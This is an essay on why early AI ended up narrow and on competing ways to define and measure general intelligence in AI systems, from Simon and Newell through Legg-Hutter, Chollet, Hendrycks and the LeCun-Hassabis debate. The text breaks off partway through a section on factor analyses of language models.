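Simon and Newell had expected much faster progress. Their paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) was based on an address Simon gave in November 1957 to specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. He said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

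The address also contained four forecasts for the next ten years. The best known, quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one chess player recalls laughing at this because he knew too much about chess. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, about thirty years late.

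*The Lighthill Report 1973*, an online history, mentions another forecast, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had done so by 1967. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle since the 1930s, but a person had posed the problem. Simon and Newell also expected computers to write music that critics valued, a forecast that is hard to score because critics disagree. Their fourth forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. It did better than the others because computer models became a major influence on psychology, though most theories never took that form.

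The prediction that machines would handle the full range of human problems had no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines that Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reads the address as looking about ten years ahead, and judges that some sixty years later we were "still some distance" from the future it described. The chess forecast did come true, but the program that fulfilled it could only play chess.

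### Knowledge of one field

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. His survey appeared with replies from other researchers in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. He concluded that automation techniques had succeeded only when their designers built in extensive, detailed knowledge of the problem, and that attempts at generality had disappointed.

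Lighthill's main example of success was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound into fragments and measures their masses, and a chemist has to infer how the atoms were joined. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 structures, and 20 carbons with 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart to discard most candidates and rank the rest.

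DENDRAL was an early *expert system*, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to problems in one field. Researchers at Stanford University developed another, MYCIN, in the 1970s. It recommended treatments for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules. One rule identified a likely type of bacterium from where the sample came from and how the infection had probably entered the body. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked outside specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Although the sample was small, MYCIN's performance was comparable to the experts'.

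MYCIN's developers then took out the medical rules and kept the part that drew conclusions from them. Other people could fill this shell with rules for a different field, and one group used it to interpret tests of lung function. The shell was fairly general, but it couldn't solve anything until someone supplied the knowledge. This is good evidence that MYCIN's ability came mostly from its medical rules.

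The knowledge also had gaps that a doctor's knowledge would not have. In 1984 John McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN would treat cholera with two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, although the patient would die long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN had no rules for keeping a patient alive in the meantime because nobody had thought to write them.

If programs lacked knowledge, one remedy was to write down much more of it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to do this for everyday facts, such as that people stay dead once they die. Its staff entered millions of statements over several decades. Cyc had some practical uses, but it did not become a general problem solver. People know a great deal that they have never put into words, and writing it out by hand may be too slow.

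### Practice and an exact score

A machine can easily practice a closed task, which has fixed rules and a clear result. Roitblat notes that computers can play chess or Go against each other with nobody present, because a program can represent the whole game exactly. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached the level of the best human players after about 1.5 million games against itself.

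Simple rules and an exact score help explain which tasks machines mastered, but they did not guarantee quick success. Go has both, yet for decades programs played it far worse than professionals. AlphaGo needed better learning methods and much more computing power than earlier programs had.

### What people would pay for

Software buyers usually want a particular job done. In the 1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts, because mistakes were expensive. A program that was slightly better at solving problems in general would have been much harder to sell.

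Research funders also became wary of general AI. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the Science Research Council wanted Lighthill's advice to help it decide on funding requests. Lighthill supported work on practical automation and on models of the brain, but strongly criticized the research meant to connect them, which included robots and programs for common-sense problem solving. An overview written decades later for an online copy of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

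However, Lighthill's report came too late to be the original cause. Roitblat dates the turn from general intelligence to specific problems to the end of the 1960s, when researchers had already seen programs like GPS struggle. The report also mainly concerned British research, and narrow systems dominated in the United States too. The loss of funding probably prolonged the narrow period, but money alone would not have ended it, since Cyc had funding for decades and still fell short.

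### Computing power and data

Lighthill was also wrong about some of the limits. He wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, neural networks from Bell Labs were reading several million bank checks a day.

The researchers who built handwriting-recognition systems had faster computers, large collections of handwriting to train on, and better methods. The same combination produced a large advance in image recognition in 2012. A neural network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs, failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best competition entry. Its basic training method dated from the 1980s, which suggests that a shortage of computing power and examples had limited what the method could do.

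More computing power barely helps a program that searches blindly through 10²⁰ paths, but it helps a lot if the program can learn from examples which paths to ignore. Learning also meant that developers no longer had to write down every piece of knowledge by hand. AlexNet was still narrow, because its examples covered a single task. To train a general-purpose model, developers needed examples covering almost everything. Nobody had that much computer-readable text before the Internet, so Newell and Simon lacked the data to build a broad system this way.

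### What people find easy

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they require enormous processing. Abstract reasoning feels harder because it evolved recently.

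Lighthill had described the same contrast. In 1972 an automatic landing system already outperformed human pilots, and regulators had required evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Robotics researchers were still struggling to match the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. The landing system received its position as a few exact measurements, whereas a robot had to find a block in a camera image before deciding what to do with it.

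Moravec's paradox explains why robots lagged, but not why programs that needed no perception or movement were also narrow. Some researchers avoided the problem of perception by giving their programs written statements of where each block was on a table. Lighthill found that even these programs worked only when researchers had built in substantial knowledge of the particular problem.

### Did AI's successes just lose the name?

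Some people object that AI looks less successful than it has been because we stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Few people still thought so after engines won by searching a tree of moves.

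Writers have disagreed about whether automatic landing counts as AI. Kurzweil counted software that lands airplanes as narrow AI. Lighthill counted the landing system of his day as ordinary control engineering, and used its success to show how little AI had achieved by comparison. Classifying that system as AI would have improved the field's record without any change in the technology.

Changing the label is sometimes fair. Chess engines showed that a program could win at chess without general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test of it.

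Relabeling also can't explain why no system did many tasks well. Counting every landing system, check reader and chess engine as AI makes the list of successes longer, but each machine on it still does one job. The best candidate for a general system that lost the AI label is probably software for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when the goal and the limits can be written as simple equations and inequalities. The same program can plan a refinery's output or a delivery company's routes. But someone has to turn each problem into mathematics first, as with GPS.

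## What would count as improving problem-solving ability in general?

Ernst and Newell listed eleven kinds of problem that GPS solved. Suppose a rival program had solved only six of them, but with much harder examples of each. Ernst and Newell would have needed a rule for weighing the range of problems against their difficulty to decide which program was the better general problem solver. Researchers have since proposed several such rules, and a change to a system can count as an improvement under one but not another.

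### Two systems and four tasks

Suppose testers score a chess engine and a more general system out of 100 on chess, translation, route planning and fault-finding. The engine scores 100 on chess and 0 on the other tasks, while the general system scores 40 on all four. The engine's unweighted average is 25, and the general system's is 40.

A chess club might care mostly about chess. If it gives chess a weight of 0.7 and each of the other tasks 0.1, the engine scores 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the generalist still scores 40. With the same two systems, the engine scores higher whenever chess has a weight above 0.4.

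Suppose two teams try to improve the generalist. The first raises its chess score to 100 and leaves the other three scores at 40, so its average becomes (100 + 40 + 40 + 40)/4 = 55. The second raises all four scores by 10, which brings both the average and the lowest score from 40 to 50. Most people would call the second change the more general improvement, but the first produces a higher average because it adds 60 points in total, compared with 40 for the second.

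A one-point gain may not mean the same thing on each task. Raising a translation score from 40 to 50 might take a year of research, while raising a chess score from 40 to 100 might take an afternoon, because the team could connect the system to the chess engine Stockfish.

### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing a short list of tasks by including everything a computer could simulate. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula is

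Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the agent π in that environment, where the total reward is at most 1. *K*(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

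Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. Three environments with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits therefore have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8, 0.5 and 0 in them gets a weighted total of 0.1 + 0.016 + 0, or about 0.116. Raising its result in the first environment from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 0.0125, more than twelve times the roughly 0.001 it would gain by going from 0 to a perfect result in the third.

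Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, and intelligent reasoning favors simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A formula with fourth powers fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

On this measure, a change is an improvement if it earns more reward across many environments, especially simple ones. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with very basic learning programs. One keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. It cannot learn to alternate between two actions, because it keeps no record of what it just did. A second program remembers one step further back, so it can. A third also considers the next two rewards instead of one, so it will climb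 a playground slide, giving up a small reward now for a larger one on the way down. Even the first program would outscore Deep Blue, because Deep Blue would miss the simplest patterns in almost every environment except chess.

No one can compute the sum exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and *K* is not computable. Confirming that a 100-bit program is the shortest for its environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can always tell which is which. However long the search has run, continuing it might still turn up a shorter program.

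Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition rather than a practical test. They compare their definition with that of randomness, which isn't wrong just because no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) agree that the formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and estimate its value by running agents on a random sample of programs.

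A more serious difficulty is that *K* depends on the programming language. Changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program, so Legg and Hutter call *K* "nearly independent" of the choice. But 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could also design a language with a one-bit command for the whole of chess, which would give chess a weight of ½ and Deep Blue an excellent score. The formula therefore still lets people choose their own weights, as the chess club could. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial", citing a later paper that Hutter co-wrote.

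### How efficiently a system learns

A program could earn a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure because its developers had stored good answers to a great many simple environments. Chollet would give it little credit for that. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which depends on four things besides the skill a system reaches:

- *Scope* is the range of tasks under consideration. Efficiency at learning board games is not efficiency at learning in general.
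- *Priors* are what the system has before it starts learning a task, such as the chess features that grandmasters helped put into Deep Blue.
- *Experience* is what it takes in while learning, such as AlphaZero's 44 million training games.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond that experience. It is zero if the system has already seen every question and its answer.

Leaving out most of the detail, his measure is the average over the tasks in scope of

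skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 80 at a new card game. Each starts with 10 units of relevant prior knowledge, but the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. If the generalization difficulty is 1 for both, the first scores 80/20 = 4 and the second scores 80/1,000 = 0.08. The actual gap would be wider because the second program's extra practice would leave less of the game new to it, which lowers its generalization difficulty.

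Chollet argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a task if they can give it unlimited priors or training data. Such skill doesn't count as general problem-solving ability because it is weak evidence of how the system would do on a task its developers hadn't prepared it for. AlphaZero trained for only hours, but it learned very slowly relative to the number of games it played. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, less than half a percent of AlphaZero's total.

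On this view, improving means reaching the same skill with less help, or handling tasks that have less in common with past experience. Training the generalist on ten times as much data might raise all four of its scores without making it any more efficient, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

Testers could use what Legg and Hutter call a *dynamic test*, giving a system a series of unfamiliar problems, telling it how it did after each one, and measuring how quickly it improves. Such tests are expensive with people because someone has to act as the teacher, but a program can do this for machines. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to compare people and machines more fairly. The puzzles rely on basic knowledge that he considers close to what people are born with.

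Priors and experience are very hard to measure. Nobody can quantify how much evolution contributes to a person's ability to solve a puzzle, or how much of a language model's training text is relevant to that puzzle. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of shortest programs, so they have the same computability problem as Legg and Hutter's weights.

People also do not always care about efficiency. The manager of a water-treatment plant wants the pump to work, and will not mind if the system that fixes it needed a vast amount of training. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only need a fixed task done. His measure, efficiency, matters more when the next fault may be unlike any before it.

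### A grid of performance and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates a system's skill separately from its range. The rows are levels of performance. An "emerging" system performs at roughly the level of an unskilled person, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" system matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" matches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

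A system improves by moving up a row or by moving from the narrow column to the general one. The chess engine belongs in the top row of the narrow column. Raising the generalist's chess score to 100 would not move it up the general column, because its other scores would still be too low. Raising all four scores by 10 would move it up only if it then passed the next threshold, so a real but modest improvement may not change its row.

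The grid avoids the need to weigh range against skill, but someone still has to decide how many tasks, and which ones, make a system general. A system that is much better at some tasks than others is also hard to place. Two later papers differ on where Morris and colleagues put the language models of the time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives their level as "Emerging AGI" (artificial general intelligence), while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives it as "Competent" narrow AI. Both descriptions could fit a model that was competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, and much weaker at most others.

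### Measuring machines against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides human thinking into ten components, each worth 10 points. The components are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on mental tests.

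| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In one reasoning test, the system must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt is right or wrong. In a test of memory storage, it must recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. People can grade a system by hand from the test descriptions, though two graders may disagree.

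A system scores higher on this measure by getting closer to an educated adult's performance on any component. Once it has all 10 points for mathematics, further progress in mathematics doesn't raise its score, so it can't make up for poor memory by proving theorems that no person could prove.

High scores on other abilities can still make up for poor memory in the total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) notes that a system scoring 90% on speed gains 9 points even if it cannot store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weightings "could be reasonable" and that the total "could be misleading". They say a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

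Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a gap in a model's abilities. A model that can hold a very long text in its working memory may appear to remember a project because its users give it the entire record again each time. The researchers expect this approach to break down on work that builds up over days or weeks.

The 57% is now an old result. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the much stronger models released since.

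### Making weaknesses count for more

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a plain average lets strengths cancel out serious weaknesses, and considers averages that depend more on the low scores. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of 1/score, and it penalizes low scores even more heavily. The two improvements to the generalist raise these averages by different amounts.

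| Change to the generalist | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess raised to 100 | 55 | 50.3 | 47.1 | 40 |
| All four scores raised by 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Fourati's measure averages the scores over the range of means from the harmonic to the arithmetic. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. Applied to the table above, it gives about 50.5 for the chess improvement and 50 for the broad one, so the narrow gain scores slightly higher even on this stricter measure.

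Zeros cause another problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had counted its missing memory storage as 1 out of 100 instead, the result would have been about 39%. The choice more than doubles the result, though hardly anyone could say which number better describes a model that remembers nothing.

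Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support for his measure, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

### Is there a correct set of weights?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that proposals like these measure different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. It checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks against several kinds of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The grid, the score based on human abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency did not. One person did all the scoring, so the result illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it.

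Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject any single scale of general intelligence as arbitrary. They imagine someone weighting every type of task and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for failing badly at something important. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number. Fourati's penalty for weaknesses is open to the same objection, because someone has to choose its strength.

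They also object to treating people as the standard, because apes presumably have some general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. By this argument, Hendrycks and colleagues' score measures how closely a system matches one kind of human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably accept much of that, since their stated target is an educated adult and they deliberately leave out physical skills.

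The scoring method can change the result even when the questions stay the same. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 121.4 by one standard method and 80.7 by another. Several other models in the study got identical IQs from both methods, so the gap may be partly due to how the study applied the methods.

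Someone with a particular purpose can base the weights on it. A water company could record how its engineers spend a year and weight each task by the hours it takes or by how serious a mistake would be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, because they treat generality as relative to the goals and environments of interest. But a hospital would choose different weights for equally good reasons, and neither set would measure ability in general.

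### Being better at everything

An obvious reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a system that is better at every task must be better under any positive weighting. If *a* and *b* are two systems' scores on a task and *w* is its weight, the difference between their weighted averages is the sum of *w*(*a* − *b*) over all tasks. When every weight is positive and *a* is larger than *b* on every task, every term is positive, so the sum is too. The result also holds if the systems tie on some tasks, as long as the first system scores higher on at least one task and lower on none. Both changes to the generalist therefore count as improvements, whatever positive weights a tester prefers.

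GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten components and the same on the other three. GPT-5 is therefore ahead under any weighting that counts at least one of those seven, and the two models tie if only the other three count. The size of the improvement on these tests depends on the weights. It is 30 points with equal weights, 70 if only on-the-spot reasoning counts, and zero if only memory storage does.

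The reply does not help when each system is better at something. If the choice is between raising the generalist's chess score to 100 and raising all its scores by 10, the first raises the weighted average more whenever chess has a weight above one-sixth. When people and machines are compared, each is usually better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this to continue, because they think people will keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from human minds. Their argument about weights doesn't depend on that forecast.

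Long lists of tasks also make it hard for one system to win on every task. If a new model has a 95% chance of beating the old one on each of 100 tasks, and the results are independent, its chance of winning on all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real results are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but a long enough list will often include a task on which the new model does worse. A more practical test is to try many reasonable weightings of the tasks and see whether the ranking changes. The generalist beats the chess engine whenever chess has a weight below 0.4, and few people looking for a general problem solver would give chess more weight than that.

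Even improvement on every task on the list covers only those tasks, and four specialist programs bundled together could achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests, and suggest rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones. Keeping whole kinds of task secret until the system is finished would be a stricter check. Testers would need fewer of these precautions, and could worry less about how much each task should count, if getting better at some tasks reliably made a system better at the rest.

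## Is there a general ability to improve, or only many separate skills?

If many tasks drew on the same underlying ability, getting better at some of them would reliably make a system better at others. A well-known mathematical result, that every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems, seems to rule out such a shared ability.

### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose a program has to predict which of three pumps will fail this month. Each pump either fails or keeps working, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. If the program then learns that pumps 1 and 2 have failed, only two outcomes remain possible, because pump 3 may either fail or keep working.

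| Pump 1 | Pump 2 | Pump 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fails | Fails | Works |

A learner that expects patterns to continue will predict that pump 3 fails, and one that expects patterns to break will predict that it works. Each is right in one of the two possible cases, so both average 50%, the same as tossing a coin. More data doesn't help, because even when the results for nineteen of twenty pumps are known, two of the 1,048,576 possible combinations still fit, and they differ on the last pump.

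David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible set of answers is equally likely, every learner averages 50% on yes-or-no questions it has not yet seen. This is one of several *no free lunch theorems*. According to another, every learner does badly on some task that a different learner does perfectly. People often cite these theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs a method designed for it.

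Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) that the average covers the wrong problems. It counts every possible set of answers equally, and almost all of them have no pattern. At most one string of zeros and ones in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data usually has much shorter descriptions. For example, pumps on the same power supply tend to fail together. A learner that expects such patterns to continue will do better than chance.

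Goldblum and colleagues checked this by using neural networks to compress data. Suppose a table contains 10,000 yes-or-no answers, which normally take 10,000 bits to store. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time, each answer takes only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, so the whole list takes about 1,520 bits, plus a description of the network. If the answers had no pattern, describing the network would almost always take more bits than it saved. The researchers achieved large savings on most of the tables they tried and on two collections of photographs.

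Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for photographs on tables of other data, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, by turning each row into a small image with one pixel per entry. Neighboring pixels in these images had no particular relationship, which should have put the networks at a disadvantage, but they still learned well. In another experiment, the early language model GPT-3 gave much lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. The researchers conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can handle a wide range of real problems.

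This is good evidence that a *method* can be general, but weaker evidence for a general ability in a trained system, because the researchers trained a new network for each table. The method could work even if learning to predict flight delays did not help any network predict clicks.

The theorem still rules out a learner that does well on every conceivable problem or learns without assuming anything. For example, knowing three digits of a random door code doesn't help anyone guess the fourth. A particular system may also miss patterns that do exist. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out some procedures that are very simple to describe.

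### The case for specialists

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long criticized the goal of artificial general intelligence. With three co-authors, he sets out an alternative in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Human ability is specialized, so people are not an example of general intelligence.
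2. When resources are limited, a specialist will usually outperform a generalist.
3. Researchers should therefore stop aiming for generality and build systems that quickly learn to do important tasks extremely well.

They support the claim about people with the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is good at chess only by human standards, because computers play far better. They argue that evolution prepared people to survive in the physical world, that we learn well only within the range of tasks it prepared us for, and that we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice what we cannot do.

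If Anyone Builds It agrees that people cannot learn everything, but argues that their ability to learn is still general. Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet people have since built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale. That range is hard to explain if people can only learn tasks much like those their ancestors faced. Carlsen's defeats show that human ability has limits, but a general learner doesn't have to be the best at everything it learns.

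In the argument about resources, a system that divides 100 units of effort equally among ten tasks can give each task 10 units. With a million tasks, each gets 0.0001. A specialist could spend all 100 units on one task. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no free lunch theorem and examples from biology, where an adaptation that helps an animal in one environment often makes it less suited to another. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that made a large advance in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that problem.

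But the calculation assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 10 units of effort, of which 8 go into groundwork common to all ten, such as learning to read. Ten specialists would need 10 × 10 = 100 units, while one generalist would need only 8 + (10 × 2) = 28. If the tasks shared nothing, the generalist would also need 100 units. The best choice therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and we can't learn that about real tasks from the no free lunch theorem.

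Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a similar structure, but they warn that it can also hurt, because a change to the weights that improves one task may make another worse. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each input through only some of their parts, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialization inside the model. That is a fair description, but someone who uses such a model for both law and chemistry is still using a single system.

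### Hassabis's reply

LeCun had made his case in public before the paper appeared. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish universal intelligence from general intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. General intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, is the ability to learn any task a computer could perform, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks human brains have general intelligence, and called them "extremely general".

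The paper argues that people have neither kind of general ability. Even if a brain could in principle learn any computable task, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The claim about a tiny fraction is true, but it has the same weakness as the no free lunch theorem. A problem with 20 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules connecting inputs to outputs. Nobody could learn more than a tiny share of those rules, mainly because most are long lists of random answers. Failing to learn them is very weak evidence of how well someone would cope with a new disease or a broken pump.

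Hassabis's position that people could learn anything with enough time and memory also has a weakness, because it doesn't account for what they can learn in a lifetime. By that standard, a slow learner with an unlimited notebook might be considered as general as a quick one.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace artificial general intelligence with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

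Most people would call such a system general, and it would certainly have general problem-solving ability as defined earlier, which includes learning to solve new kinds of problems. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which also concerns learning new skills. They differ from him mainly in refusing to call this ability general and in not wanting to use people as the benchmark.

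They anticipate the objection that this is only a dispute about words, and answer that the name of a goal affects what researchers build. If people are the model of generality, developers may try to copy human abilities and neglect useful work that no person can do. The concern is reasonable, but developers could avoid this mistake and still use the word "general".

They reject one well-known definition of AGI because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own proposal has the same problem. Checking that an SAI system could learn to beat people at *any* human task would take a similar list. They also don't say how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful, so testers would still disagree about what to include.

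In practice, Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from many specialists, and think it very unlikely that one system would be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. They also doubt that language models are the right foundation, because small errors can build up as a model generates text one piece at a time. If each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, a passage of 100 pieces has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of containing no errors. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single mistake spoils the answer, so it applies less to models that can check and correct their work.

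They prefer systems built around a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change so that the system can plan ahead. Neither preference follows from their definition, and they acknowledge that SAI does not require a particular design. A single large model that learned new tasks quickly enough would qualify.

### The common factor in human test scores

Psychologists have used statistics for more than a century to study whether people rely on a shared ability for different tasks. In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests, including tests as different as vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. Spearman attributed the pattern to a common factor he called *g*, for "general".

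A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relationship. Using the correlations, a statistician can find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This is the *first principal component*. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at a positive value *r*, the share of the variation it captures is

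*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% of the variance in scores. For broad sets of human tests, the share is typically between 40% and 50%.

This doesn't explain why the scores are correlated. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, which gives a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the same 55% as before, even though probably no single ability is common to all ten.

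Another possible cause is that good health and schooling improve many separate skills. Skills might also help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn history and mathematics. Psychologists still disagree about how much each cause contributes.

The common factor also describes differences within a group, rather than what any one person can do. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and no measurable *g*, however capable everyone was. In discussing AI, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. A model's ability to do many things is therefore not, by itself, evidence of *g*.

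### Looking for a common factor in AI

Several researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tests and found three factors, which they described as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. The same year, David Ilić reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard.

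Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor again in 2024, using 591 models and 12 tests. They left open whether it reflected something like intelligence or only acquired knowledge. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analyzed about 80 models on eight common tests. One component accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

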